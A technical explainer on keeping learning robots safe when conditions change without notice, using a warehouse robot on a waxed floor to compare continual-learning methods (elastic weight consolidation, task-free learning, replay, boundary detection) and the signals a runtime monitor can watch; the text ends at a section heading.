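# Safe behavior under distribution shifts without announced boundaries

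## What it means for conditions to change without notice

A distribution shift occurs when the conditions a learning system works in stop matching those it learned from. The problem is older than modern machine learning. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1970 model of a system in "switching" environments as one of the earliest treatments. Sometimes a person or a signal marks the change, as when an operator loads a new map. Safety is harder when the change is unmarked, because the system keeps applying its old behavior until it or somebody nearby notices that conditions have changed.

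Suppose a warehouse robot decides once per second how fast to drive and, if something is ahead, where to brake. It learned on dry concrete, where it drives at 2 meters per second and brakes one meter before a shelf. Its safety condition is to stop at least half a meter short of any shelf or person, and every step at which it breaks that condition is a violation. Then a cleaning crew waxes the floor, and nobody tells the robot. A sliding vehicle's stopping distance is v²/2μg, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. With μ at 0.6 (an illustrative figure, like the others in this example), the robot stops in 0.34 meters and meets the condition. Wax lowers μ to 0.2, which triples the stopping distance to 1.02 meters, and the robot slides into the shelf.

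The dry floor is one regime, a period in which the process that produces the robot's data stays the same, and so do the results of its actions. The waxed floor is another. The moment when the regime changes is called a task boundary. The term comes from continual learning, the study of systems that learn from a changing stream of data, where the regimes are usually training tasks. Because no external signal marks this boundary for the robot, the change is an unannounced shift.

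Notice of a change can be partial. NS-Gym is a set of simulated environments whose rules change during a run. In one, a frozen lake becomes more slippery as an agent tries to cross it. The agent may get no message, a message that the ice has changed but not by how much, or the new slip probability. The warehouse robot gets no message. If its own monitor later raises an alarm, that is detection, and the shift still counts as unannounced. In six of the eleven earlier models that Keplinger and colleagues tabulate, the agent is assumed to receive notice of the change.

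### The transition window

Suppose the crew finishes at two in the morning and the robot drives onto the wax at once. Its monitor raises an alarm only after forty seconds of odd stops. The alarm takes five more seconds to reach the motion planner, which then cuts the top speed to 1.5 meters per second. The lower speed prevents collisions, but the robot still violates its half-meter clearance because it takes 0.57 meters to stop and ends up 0.43 meters from the shelf. Ten minutes later it has learned to brake earlier. The transition window, which runs from the change until safe behavior returns, has lasted 645 steps: 40 before detection, 5 between detection and response, and 600 of recovery.

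The worst harm can occur in a shorter part. In this example, all the collisions happen in the first 45 steps. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, likewise places the critical risk in the transient period, while the agent detects, interprets and adapts to the change.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 addresses a similar problem by defining a fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault in a vehicle's electronics to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. The standard does not cover a waxed floor, which is not an electronic fault, but detection and response must still fit within the time available. If the next shelf is one second away, a forty-second detection delay makes any response too late. *Process Improvements for Determining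 Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they judge subjectively when the hazard begins. With an unannounced shift, the start of the interval is uncertain too, since afterwards perhaps nobody can say exactly when the floor changed.

Robots can fail after a change even when the change is visible. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen pretrained robot policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated manipulation tasks. Both runs in a pair repeat the same actions up to a trigger point. Then one of eight events occurs in only one of the runs, such as a target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. These events lowered success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and policies failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks they had solved undisturbed.

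Many such policies issue actions in batches, so part of the loss comes from queued actions that still run after the event, before the policy receives a new image. A separate monitor that detects the change during that time is of little use unless it can cancel the queue. But a gap remained at every setting when the researchers varied how many actions ran between observations, and in most runs the policy did receive a fresh observation after the event. So some of the loss occurs because the policy can't recover and finish the task even after receiving evidence of the change.

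How recovery is measured also matters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines recovery time as the number of steps after a shift until the agent's average performance, smoothed over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of what an ideal policy for the new conditions would earn. If performance means boxes delivered, the robot can have an excellent recovery time while still committing violations, because braking late saves time. Safe behavior therefore has to be measured separately.

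### What changes

| Kind of shift | What changes | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs; the right answer to a given input stays the same | The wax gleams in the camera image |
| Concept shift | The right answer to a given input | Yellow tape used to mark a loading bay and now marks a no-go area |
| Dynamics shift | The result of an action in a given state | The same braking command lets the robot travel three times as far |
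| Safety shift | Which states and actions count as safe | Night workers arrive on foot, and half a meter is no longer enough |

The terminology is inconsistent enough to cause confusion. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven terms for a change in the right answer to a given input, and one of them, "concept shift", is also used there for any sudden drift. Dynamics shift is closely related to concept shift. Tomashevskiy's survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (2026) suggests treating the state as the input and the transition probability as the target. On that reading, a dynamics shift is a concept shift in how the world responds.

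One coat of wax can produce several of these changes at once, and the robot may be able to sense only some of them. A glossy wax changes both the camera image and the braking, so the robot has a visible warning, while a matte wax changes only the braking. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied shifts like the matte wax in simulation: a heavy load that looks light, a weakened joint, a controller that lags. Across eleven such shifts, five robot policies that could not adjust succeeded 27.8% of the time on average. Inferring the change from the motion of the robot's joints, since the camera showed no evidence of it, and correcting the commands accordingly raised the average to 62.9%.

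*Planning for Change* (2026) describes the case closest to the waxed floor. A robot trained only on a surface with a friction coefficient of 1.0 pushes a block across a table with three patches, whose coefficients are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The policy pushes well at first but gets worse once the block enters the patch with the highest friction, and eventually the gripper loses contact. A person checking the robot would most likely have watched the start of the run, when nothing had gone wrong.

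Changes in inputs are sometimes mild, but they can also lower performance substantially. RoboAda cites a benchmark on which changes to colors and layout alone lowered policies' success rates by at most 6 points, while changes to the physics, combined with table geometry and camera pose, lowered one policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2%. In LIBERO-MAX, however, camera shifts and sensor noise together lowered success rates by between 13.3 and 49.7 points, often as much as moving the target did. The likely reason is that moving the camera is only partly a covariate shift. The same pixel now corresponds to a different place on the table, so the same image requires a different reach.

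Under the other kinds of shift, the count of violations will rise sooner or later. In a safety shift, the meaning of "safe" changes, so the count relies on an outdated rule, and a robot can follow that rule perfectly while endangering people. Tomashevskiy gives the example of an autonomous car with a limit of 40 miles per hour, set from its test environment. That limit is dangerous on a highway where traffic moves faster, and off-road, where the car should go much slower. The goal of avoiding harm stays the same, but the concrete rule that once served it, such as braking one meter before the shelf, becomes outdated.

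### How the change unfolds

An abrupt change happens at a definite moment, as when the crew waxes the whole floor in one night. The drift literature divides slower change into two kinds. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "gradual" only for a transition in which an old and a new process coexist, and "incremental" for one in which a single process changes slightly at every step. If the crew waxes one aisle per night, the change is gradual, since for a week some stops are on wax and some on concrete. Wax that wears thin over a month is an example of incremental change. Recurring change returns the system to conditions it has met before, for instance if the crew comes on the first Monday of every month.

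Incremental drift has no distinct boundary between old and new, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out. Strictly, then, no two nights belong to the same regime while the wax is wearing down, and there is no exact moment of change for an alarm to detect. "Regime" is still a useful approximation for a stretch over which the process changes too little to matter for braking.

The patterns also require opposite treatment of old evidence. The robot should discard it quickly after an abrupt change but keep it under recurring change, because the dry floor will return. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing any memory mechanism on one case where old experience should be discarded and another where it should be reused.

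### A decision process with a hidden regime

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, has a standard way to describe all this. A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. A reward is a number that scores each step for usefulness, such as how many boxes were moved. A safety cost is a number that scores each step for harm, here 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A transition law gives the probability of each next state, s′, from the current state s and the action a. The possible states and actions, the transition law and the reward make up a Markov decision process, and adding costs with limits makes it a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey,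 Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual safe objective, which is to earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost under a limit.

On the waxed floor this description fails. The robot has the same position, the same speed and the same braking command as the night before, and it gets a different result. The repair is to add a regime variable z that the robot cannot observe, and to let everything else depend on it:

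- next state: s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, z)
- reward: r(s, a, z)
- safety cost: c(s, a, z)

Tomashevskiy uses a model of this form. The problem is difficult because z is hidden from the robot. If the robot could read z, the builder would add it to the state and have an ordinary problem again, with a policy such as "brake at 1 meter when dry and at 1.6 meters when waxed".

We must also assume something about how z changes. Choi, Yeung and Zhang state in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that the task is impossible if changes follow no regularity. They assume a small number of hidden modes, with fixed probabilities of switching between them. Their example is an elevator with a morning rush, an evening rush and a quiet period, where the controller can infer the mode only from who calls the elevator and where they get off. The assumption reduces the data needed, because there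 are fewer parameters to learn. In their traffic-light problem, with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, their formulas give 393 parameters, compared with 1,152 for a general hidden-state model. The switching model in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is based on the same idea.

They also assume that mode changes don't depend on what the controller does. A robot that drips oil on its own route would violate that assumption.

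Two common practices in the field are poorly suited to cases like the waxed floor. The first is limiting expected cost. The robot's average cost over a year can stay under the limit even if nearly every violation falls in the eleven minutes after a waxing. The second is assuming that the agent knows the boundaries. Coursey and colleagues do both, and say so openly. They argue that without known boundaries, their results would depend on the quality of a separate mechanism for identifying the task. Assuming known boundaries is fair when comparing learning methods, but it leaves open what happens when such a mechanism is slow or wrong.

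### Three answers and what each must know

One answer is to build a learner that does not need boundaries. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that many continual-learning methods do need them, for instance to decide when to refresh a memory of old examples or replace a stored copy of the model. Task-free learning drops that requirement. Such methods are often called "task agnostic", but the term is ambiguous. It can mean that the learner does not know the task in training, or in testing, or when it switches, or that there are no discrete tasks at all. A task-free learner does not need to know when conditions changed, but it does need plenty of feedback from the new conditions before they change again. Its early mistakes must also be survivable, because a robot that learns this way has to slip on a waxed floor before it can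 adapt to one.

Another approach is to detect the change and then respond. A detector needs a reference for normal data and a signal that changes when conditions do, and its builder must decide how many false alarms to accept in the warehouse. Even a prompt alarm doesn't identify the new conditions. Keplinger and colleagues separate the runtime monitor, which detects that something has changed, from the model updater, which works out the new transition law, because a system can have the monitor without the updater. A robot with only the monitor can detect that its braking rule may be wrong but has no rule to replace it with.

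The remaining answer is to act carefully whenever the system is unsure, whether or not anything has changed. This requires no boundary or theory of how regimes switch, but it does require an uncertainty estimate that rises where the policy is wrong and a fallback behavior that is safe in the new regime. On matte wax, an estimate computed from camera images may not rise at all. Hard braking, the obvious fallback for a warehouse robot, fails on wax. Tomashevskiy describes a related form of caution, which is to stay where the data still look familiar. That works while some dry aisles remain, but a slow enough drift can leave none.

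Working systems can combine these. After each batch of actions, RoboAda weighs three hypotheses for each direction of movement: that the robot is unchanged, that it now scales or offsets every command, or that its response depends on its state, as with a load in the gripper. It does this without raising an alarm or using a boundary. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the next motion well, and RoboAda makes a smaller correction where it has little evidence. Zhang and colleagues set this up using only data from the unchanged robot. But the estimate takes four to six batches to reach the true strength of the robot's response, and until then the arm moves with a partly wrong correction.

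## Deciding whether the learner may rely on task boundaries

A robot that keeps learning on the job can lose its ability to drive on an old floor as it adapts to a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because training on new data changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), including some that the earlier ability depended on. Many methods for reducing forgetting are task-aware, meaning that someone must tell the learner when one task ends and the next begins. A builder who expects unannounced shifts can use such a method anyway, infer the missing boundaries from data, or choose a method that doesn't need them.

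### Elastic weight consolidation

The standard task-aware method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. A large network has many weight settings that do equally well on a task. There is probably a good setting for the new task close to the one that solved the old task, and the method searches for it in three steps:

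1. Train on the old task until the weights settle, then store them as θ*.
2. Compute for each weight i an importance Fᵢ, which measures how much the old task depends on it.
3. Train on the new task with a penalty for moving important weights:

loss(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

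The importance Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, spells out the definition:

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ = θ*

The inputs x come from the old task, and the outputs y come from the network's own predictions after training on that task. Near a minimum of the loss, Fᵢ equals the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from the minimum.

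So the penalty requires the old weights and a sample of old inputs, both saved before training on the new task begins. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compute importance "at each task switch". A later variant, online elastic weight consolidation, keeps one running sum of importance values. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) gives the update as F̃ₖ = γF̃ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ, where γ ≤ 1 lets old tasks fade. This variant saves memory but, despite its name, still needs task boundaries. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies it to language models and still updates the sum after each completed task.

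Elastic weight consolidation works well on simple problems when the learner is given the task boundaries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

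### What a late boundary does to the penalty

Suppose the warehouse floor has been waxed for months, and the robot's braking rule has only two weights:

braking distance = u + v·d

Here d is 1 when the camera sees a dull floor and 0 when it sees a glossy one. On wax, the robot has learned u = 1.6 meters, and v is still 0 because d was never 1. Then a crew strips the wax overnight. On bare concrete, 1 meter is enough, so training now pushes u + v toward 1.

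On wax, a small change in u changes the braking distance by the same amount, and a change in v has no effect. With half the squared error as the loss, the importances are therefore 1 for u and 0 for v. If the boundary signal arrives on time, the penalty holds u at 1.6 while v moves to −0.6, and the rule gives the right braking distance on both floors. Without a penalty, training moves both weights equally. The next time the crew waxes the floor, the robot brakes at 1.3 meters, needs 1.02 meters to stop, and is left with 0.28 meters instead of the half-meter clearance it should keep.

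A late signal gives an intermediate result. Suppose it arrives halfway through training, when u = 1.45 and v = −0.15, and let λ = 1.

| Boundary signal | Final u | Final v | Braking distance on concrete | Clearance at the next waxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.60 | −0.60 | 1.00 m | 0.58 m |
| Late, importance computed from saved wax data | 1.45 | −0.45 | 1.00 m | 0.43 m |
| Late, importance computed from recent data | 1.35 | −0.25 | 1.10 m | 0.33 m |
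| Missing | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.00 m | 0.28 m |

The late signal causes two separate errors. First, the learner stores the wrong anchor, so the penalty preserves a weight that training on the new floor has already made worse. Second, if the recent data all come from concrete, the learner rates both weights as equally important. The penalty then resists further learning on concrete, which leaves the robot slightly wrong there as well as unsafe on wax. If the learner detects the first boundary but misses a later one, its old penalties remain in place, but nothing protects what it has learned since they were set.

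A builder can prepare for late signals by saving old copies of the weights and a small sample of old inputs. Van de Ven split an image dataset into five tasks and found that computing importance from 500 old examples gave a final accuracy of 84.6%, against 84.9% with all of them and 69.5% with no penalty. The builder still has to estimate which saved copy predates the change. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that anyone with a buffer of old items may do better by training on them again.

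Another workaround is to use a fixed schedule. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) recomputes importance every 10,000 steps, with no task signal. This limits the delay after a task change to one interval, but an update during a transition will consolidate a half-changed rule.

If the wax were matte, no version of the penalty would help, because the camera would show the same dull floor in both regimes and u + v would have to equal both 1 and 1.6. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of interference from forgetting, since the learner may have kept both abilities and still be unable to tell which one applies.

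### Learning without the signal

*Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018) describes a learner that penalizes changes to important weights and uses its training loss to decide when to update that penalty. When the mean and variance of its last five losses both fall below fixed thresholds, the loss has reached a plateau, and the learner computes the importance of each weight and stores the current weights. It doesn't look for another plateau until the mean loss has risen more than one standard deviation above the level of the last one. The learner computes importance on a buffer of at most 100 high-loss examples, because the latest few samples may not represent what the network has learned.

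In the warehouse, this rule would have consolidated during the uneventful months when the floor was waxed, so the penalty would already have been in place when the crew stripped the wax. The best argument for task-free consolidation is that it doesn't depend on a signal that could come too late.

Aljundi and colleagues tested the method on collision avoidance. A simulated drone flew through ten different corridors for about 20 minutes, or 10,000 frames. Its network learned from single camera images to copy the steering of an expert program, which used a laser range finder to turn toward the most open space. By the end, the network reached about 80% accuracy over all the corridors, compared with 70% for the same learner without the penalty. They then tested a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot, in a laboratory arena with one large obstacle. Its collisions fell faster with the penalty than without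 it.

These results leave a gap in a safety case because neither experiment measured collisions across a shift. The drone's score counts agreement with the expert, not crashes, and the Turtlebot's arena never changed. Aljundi and colleagues also concede that the penalty can slow adaptation when the new data are more informative than the old.

The learner never consolidates if the thresholds are too low, and thresholds that are too high make it consolidate too often and preserve things that don't matter. The rule also works only if the loss reacts to the change. An expert that steers toward open space would give the same commands on a slippery floor as on a dry one, so the loss of a learner that copies it might not peak.

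**Bayesian gradient descent.** Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, dispense with the moment of consolidation. Their learner stores two numbers for each weight, a mean μᵢ and an uncertainty σᵢ. At each update it draws random weights θᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢσᵢ, with εᵢ from a standard normal distribution, and averages over the draws:

- μᵢ ← μᵢ − η σᵢ² E[∂L/∂θᵢ]
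- σᵢ ← σᵢ √(1 + (½σᵢgᵢ)²) − ½σᵢ²gᵢ, where gᵢ = E[(∂L/∂θᵢ) εᵢ]

The quantity gᵢ is roughly the curvature of the loss times σᵢ. Where the loss curves upward, the weight matters, and its uncertainty σᵢ shrinks. Its step size shrinks too, because the step is multiplied by σᵢ². A weight with no effect on the loss keeps its uncertainty and can still change freely.

On the waxed floor, u would become slow to change and v would not. Suppose σ starts at 0.06 for both, the initial value in one of Zeno and colleagues' experiments, and months on wax lower it to 0.01 for u. After the stripping, v moves 36 times as fast as u. If the uncertainties then stayed fixed, u would account for less than 2 of the 60 centimeters of correction, and the robot would still brake at 1.58 meters the next time the floor was waxed.

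The same stiffness becomes a hazard when a stiff weight has to change. A robot that has driven on dry concrete for a year and then drives onto matte wax must revise the weights it is most certain about, but it revises those in the smallest steps.

Zeno and colleagues tested the method on shuffled-pixel digits without signaling when the task changed. It performed about as well as two methods that did receive the signal, but the network trained on each task's data 300 times, which a deployed robot never does. On a harder test, where each of five tasks introduced two new digits and the network had to choose among all ten, the method scored 19.6%. None of the eight other continual-learning and standard training methods in the comparison did much better, and a network scores about 20% if it correctly classifies only the digits from the last task.

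**Adding experts.** Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, avoid overwriting by giving unfamiliar data to a new network. A Dirichlet process is a statistical model in which the number of groups can grow with the data. Each group here is an expert made of two networks: one predicts the label y from the input x, and the other estimates how probable the input is. For each new example, the model compares these scores:

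- existing expert k: Nₖ · p(y|x, expert k) · p(x | expert k)
- a new expert: α · p(y|x, untrained expert) · p(x | untrained expert)

Nₖ is the amount of data expert k has received so far, and α sets how readily the model expands. If the new expert scores highest, the model puts the example into a short-term memory. When that memory is full, the model stops taking in data, trains a new expert on the stored examples and empties the memory.

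Forgetting almost disappears under this scheme. On an image dataset split into five tasks, the experts' accuracy on their own tasks was 88.2% both just after they learned them and at the end. But the model picked the right expert only 48% of the time, and only 31% on a version with twenty tasks, which limited overall accuracy to 45% and 20%. Lee and colleagues also tuned α so that the number of experts matched the number of tasks in their classification tests, but in a warehouse nobody knows the number of tasks in advance.

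Filling the memory also takes time. If the memory holds 500 examples and braking occurs once every ten seconds, the robot would drive on wax for 83 minutes before a suitable expert started training.

**Replay**, the simplest task-free method, keeps old examples and mixes them into training. Lee and colleagues used it as a baseline, with reservoir sampling to keep a uniform random sample of a stream of any length. Each update used one batch from the stream and an equally large one from the memory. On digits split into five tasks, replay reached 85.7% accuracy, against 93.2% for the experts and 19.4% for plain training. When they lengthened training on the five-task image dataset from one pass to ten, replay stayed at 44% because the network overfitted to the stored examples.

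With uniform sampling, if the robot has spent thirty days on concrete and one on wax, only about 3% of its memory comes from wax. The older examples help it keep skills that are still valid, but after a concept shift, such as the yellow tape's change of meaning, some of them teach the robot to drive into the no-go area. Meinert and colleagues note that tests of CLEAR, a replay method for reinforcement learning that needs no task boundaries, covered retention and new learning but not the revision of behavior that had become invalid.

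### Inferring the boundary from data

A learner can also estimate the boundary and then use a task-aware method. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay*, Pfülb and Gepperth (2021) fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the input data. The mixture generates artificial examples of old tasks for replay. It also gives each incoming batch a log-likelihood, which is low when the batch looks unlike anything seen before. The learner declares a boundary when the log-likelihood stays below 80% of its running value for more than ten test iterations, then waits at least 500 training iterations before it can declare another.

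Pfülb and Gepperth tested boundary detection on handwritten digits that arrived one class at a time. In ten repetitions, the model detected the new classes after about ten training iterations. This was an easy case, since each digit had 200 passes of training before the next appeared, and a 7 looks different from a 1. In their main experiments, they announced every boundary to both their method and elastic weight consolidation. When five digits followed five others, their method lost 0.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87.4%, and elastic weight consolidation lost 35.3 points from 97.6%. That is good evidence for replay, but these experiments didn't test how the method performs when it must find the boundaries itself.

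The 80% rule also depends on the units of the inputs, because rescaling them adds a constant to every log-likelihood and so changes the drop needed for an alarm. If the running value is negative, say −100, the threshold is −80, and normal data would set off the alarm. Formal change detectors instead use an explicit trade-off between false alarms and delay. The waiting period is also risky, because a second shift within those 500 iterations goes unmarked.

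A learner that infers which task it faces can nevertheless perform nearly as well as one that is told. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on ten Atari games in random order without telling it which game it was playing. The agent kept a statistical model of each game's observations and added a new one when none of the existing models fit recent data. Giving it the true labels improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look nothing alike, whereas matte wax would give an image-based boundary detector no such visual cue.

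### Blurred streams and lives without resets

Real changes often have no sharp boundary for a learner to detect. Van de Ven and colleagues describe data streams with a schedule, which gives the probability that each new example comes from each underlying task. These probabilities jump between 0 and 1 in a task-based stream, but rise and fall gradually in a task-free one, where tasks can also return.

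Accuracy on streams with blurred task boundaries had improved considerably by 2026. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) presents SinglePrompt, a method that freezes a large pretrained vision network and trains only a small set of added vectors and a classifier. The paper uses a test called Si-Blurry, in which some image classes belong to one task only and others appear in several. On 100 classes, seeing each example once and storing no data, SinglePrompt reached a final accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method, 52.8% for elastic weight consolidation and 10.4% for plain fine-tuning. Its final accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 88.2% as Park and colleagues varied the share of single-task classes from none to all, so the sharpness of the boundaries hardly affected accuracy.

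Part of this success comes from simplifying. Earlier methods kept a pool of prompts (learned vectors that steer the frozen network) and picked one to suit each input. Park and colleagues found that this selection contributed little, since picking at random lowered accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.9%. A rule that leaves the classifier's entries for absent classes untouched in each update mattered more. Without it, final accuracy fell to 51.8%. The rule requires a correct label for every training example as it arrives. A warehouse robot gets no comparable label for the braking distance it should have used.

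For agents that act, Meinert and colleagues argue that removing task labels is only a third of the job. They want continual reinforcement learning to meet three conditions together:

- Task-free: no outside source supplies task identities or boundaries.
- Non-episodic: the agent has one continuous life, and no reset undoes what it has done.
- Online: the agent keeps updating while it acts.

The second condition matters because resets can reveal when a task might change. Most simulators divide experience into episodes and return the agent to a starting state after each. If tasks change only between episodes, the end of an episode is a good time to consolidate, clear a memory or switch behavior, even if it isn't labeled as a boundary. The 10,000-step clock described earlier matches the length of one episode in the simulator its designers used, so the method updated in step with the resets even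 though it received no task signal.

A reset can also refill a battery, clear away fallen boxes or free a robot wedged under a shelf, and it lets the agent practice the same situation repeatedly. A robot that looks safe in a simulator with such resets may have learned to rely on help it won't get in deployment. If the agent isn't told about the reset, an unchanging world can even look like a changing one, because a resource that the agent used up reappears for no visible reason. For Meinert and colleagues, a boundary matters if the learner uses the signal or benefits from the restored state, so cutting a continuous run into segments for record-keeping does no harm.

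Training code can also contain hidden boundary information. Meinert and colleagues give the example of 3RL, whose agent infers its task from recent states, actions and rewards. The agent receives no task label, but its replay scheme keeps separate buffers for the current task and old ones, so the code needs a signal when the task changes. Tuning a method's settings over a whole simulated lifetime and then reporting results on that same lifetime is a subtler leak, because a deployed agent has only one lifetime.

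PT-DQN is one of the few methods that satisfy all three conditions. It adds a slowly changing estimate of each action's value to a fast-changing one that decays. In a simulated world whose rewards changed on a hidden schedule, it learned in one uninterrupted run without labels or resets. The three conditions are sound for testing an agent, but training a physical robot under them would be dangerous because its early mistakes would be as permanent as its later ones.

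### Whether task-free learning is safer

A task-aware learner that gets the boundary signal late can damage an old skill and then preserve the damage, as happened with the braking rule. A task-free learner can't fail this way because it needs no signal. Safety-aware versions of elastic weight consolidation also account for safety violations when measuring each parameter's importance, but a better measure doesn't help if the parameters were already damaged when they were saved as the anchor.

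The usual evidence for task-free methods measures memory, though, and not safe conduct during a change. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, sets out the most common scores. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i. After m tasks:

- average accuracy = (1/m) · Σⱼ A(m, j)
- backward transfer = (1/(m − 1)) · Σⱼ [A(m, j) − A(j, j)], summed over the first m − 1 tasks

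Each of these accuracies comes from a test at the end of training on a task, so two robots can have identical scores even if one hit forty shelves while learning and the other hit none.

Testing more often helps. It has already exposed the stability gap, described by Meinert and colleagues, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when training on a new one begins and then partly recovers. Tests at the ends of tasks miss this drop. Park and colleagues measure accuracy throughout the stream but report the average, which hides a short bad stretch just as an average cost does. A warehouse robot that was wrong at all 645 steps of its transition window would still score 99.3% over the day. A safety evaluation needs to count violations after each change and place the changes where the learner can't anticipate them.

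Silent updating is another problem. Zeno and colleagues call their algorithm "completely unaware of the notion of tasks", and a learner like that gives no signal when the floor changes. The robot may adapt to the wax within ten minutes while the forklift drivers who share the floor never hear about it. The person who approved the robot approved a particular set of weights, and updates may have changed those weights by morning. Some task-free designs, however, produce an event that a builder could log or turn into an alert.

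| Design | What it needs in place of a boundary | Event that could alert a person |
|---|---|---|
| Aljundi and colleagues | A training loss that reacts to the change | A peak in the loss |
| Zeno and colleagues | Enough data to move stiff weights | None built in |
| Lee and colleagues | A good estimate of how probable each input is | Examples that no expert explains, or a new expert |
| Reservoir replay | Old examples that are still correct | None built in |
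| Pfülb and Gepperth | Inputs that look different after the change | A declared boundary |

None of these events can serve as a safety alarm without changes. Their designers chose the thresholds to protect memory. A delay of several hundred examples may do little harm to memory, but on a waxed floor it can cause a collision.

So it is better to choose the learner and the alarm separately. Where shifts may come unannounced, a task-free learner is the better default for protecting old skills, and it can still use a boundary signal when one arrives. A separate monitor should alert people and trigger cautious behavior in time for the next shelf, however long the learner takes to settle.

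## Choosing what to watch, and probing for changes that stay hidden

The builder of a separate monitor first has to choose which signal to track. For the warehouse robot, the easiest signals to use are its raw inputs: camera images and readings of position and speed. The builder could also monitor the policy network's internal representations, the numbers the network computes on the way from an image to an action. Both are available before the robot acts, but matte wax on the floor changes neither until the robot starts to slide.

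A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so its error grows on any wax that lengthens the stop. For a hard stop from 2 meters per second, a model trained on dry concrete predicts 0.34 meters of travel. On wax the robot travels 1.02 meters, an error of 0.68 meters. A single stop is therefore enough to show clearly that the floor has changed, but the robot is already touching the shelf by the time it can measure the full error.

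Disagreement among models can give an earlier warning, because models trained on the same data tend to disagree more where those data were scarce. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes an early detector based on similar reasoning, which scored each state by how uncertain the agent was about its actions. On matte wax, however, every model receives a familiar image and speed, so they all make the same wrong prediction of 0.34 meters.

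Reward falls only when a change makes the robot less useful, and it can take a very long time to tell a real fall from bad luck. MASTER, a learning algorithm for changing environments, restarts when its results are worse than the theoretical limit for an unchanging environment. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, calculated that on their simplest test problems, MASTER would need at least 10¹⁹ episodes before this check could trigger a restart.

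Safety cost is the most direct signal, but a count of violations gives no warning before the first one. Recording the margin, which here is the robot's clearance from the shelf, gives earlier evidence. On dry concrete the robot stops 0.66 meters short of the shelf, and friction can fall by almost a third before the clearance drops below half a meter. If the floor becomes slippery over several weeks, the clearance will shrink noticeably before any violation. Recording the margin gives no warning if the floor is waxed overnight, because the first stop measured afterward is already a collision.

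Task progress, an estimate of how much of the job is done, shows when a robot has stalled but not when it brakes too late.

| Signal | Covariate shift (glossy floor) | Concept shift (yellow tape now means no-go) | Dynamics shift (matte wax) | Safety shift (half a meter is no longer enough) | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Yes | No | In speed readings, not in images | If the new workers are in view | Before acting for images, after several steps for motion |
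| Internal representations | If the network responds to gloss | No | Not before the slide | If the new workers are in view | Before acting |
| Prediction error | If the model predicts images | No | Yes | No | One step after acting |
| Disagreement among models | Usually | No | Not while inputs look familiar | If the new workers look unfamiliar | Before acting |
| Reward | If the policy makes mistakes | If someone penalizes entry | If deliveries slow down | No | After many outcomes |
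| Safety cost | If the policy makes mistakes | If someone updates the rule | Yes | If someone updates the rule | At the first violation, or earlier from the margin |
| Task progress | If the policy stalls | No | If sliding delays the job | No | Late in the task |

The columns for the yellow tape and the new clearance are nearly empty because in both cases people changed a rule, and the robot's surroundings may look and behave as before. To catch these shifts, the robot depends on someone to report the change or check some of its decisions.

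### Patterns that single steps don't show

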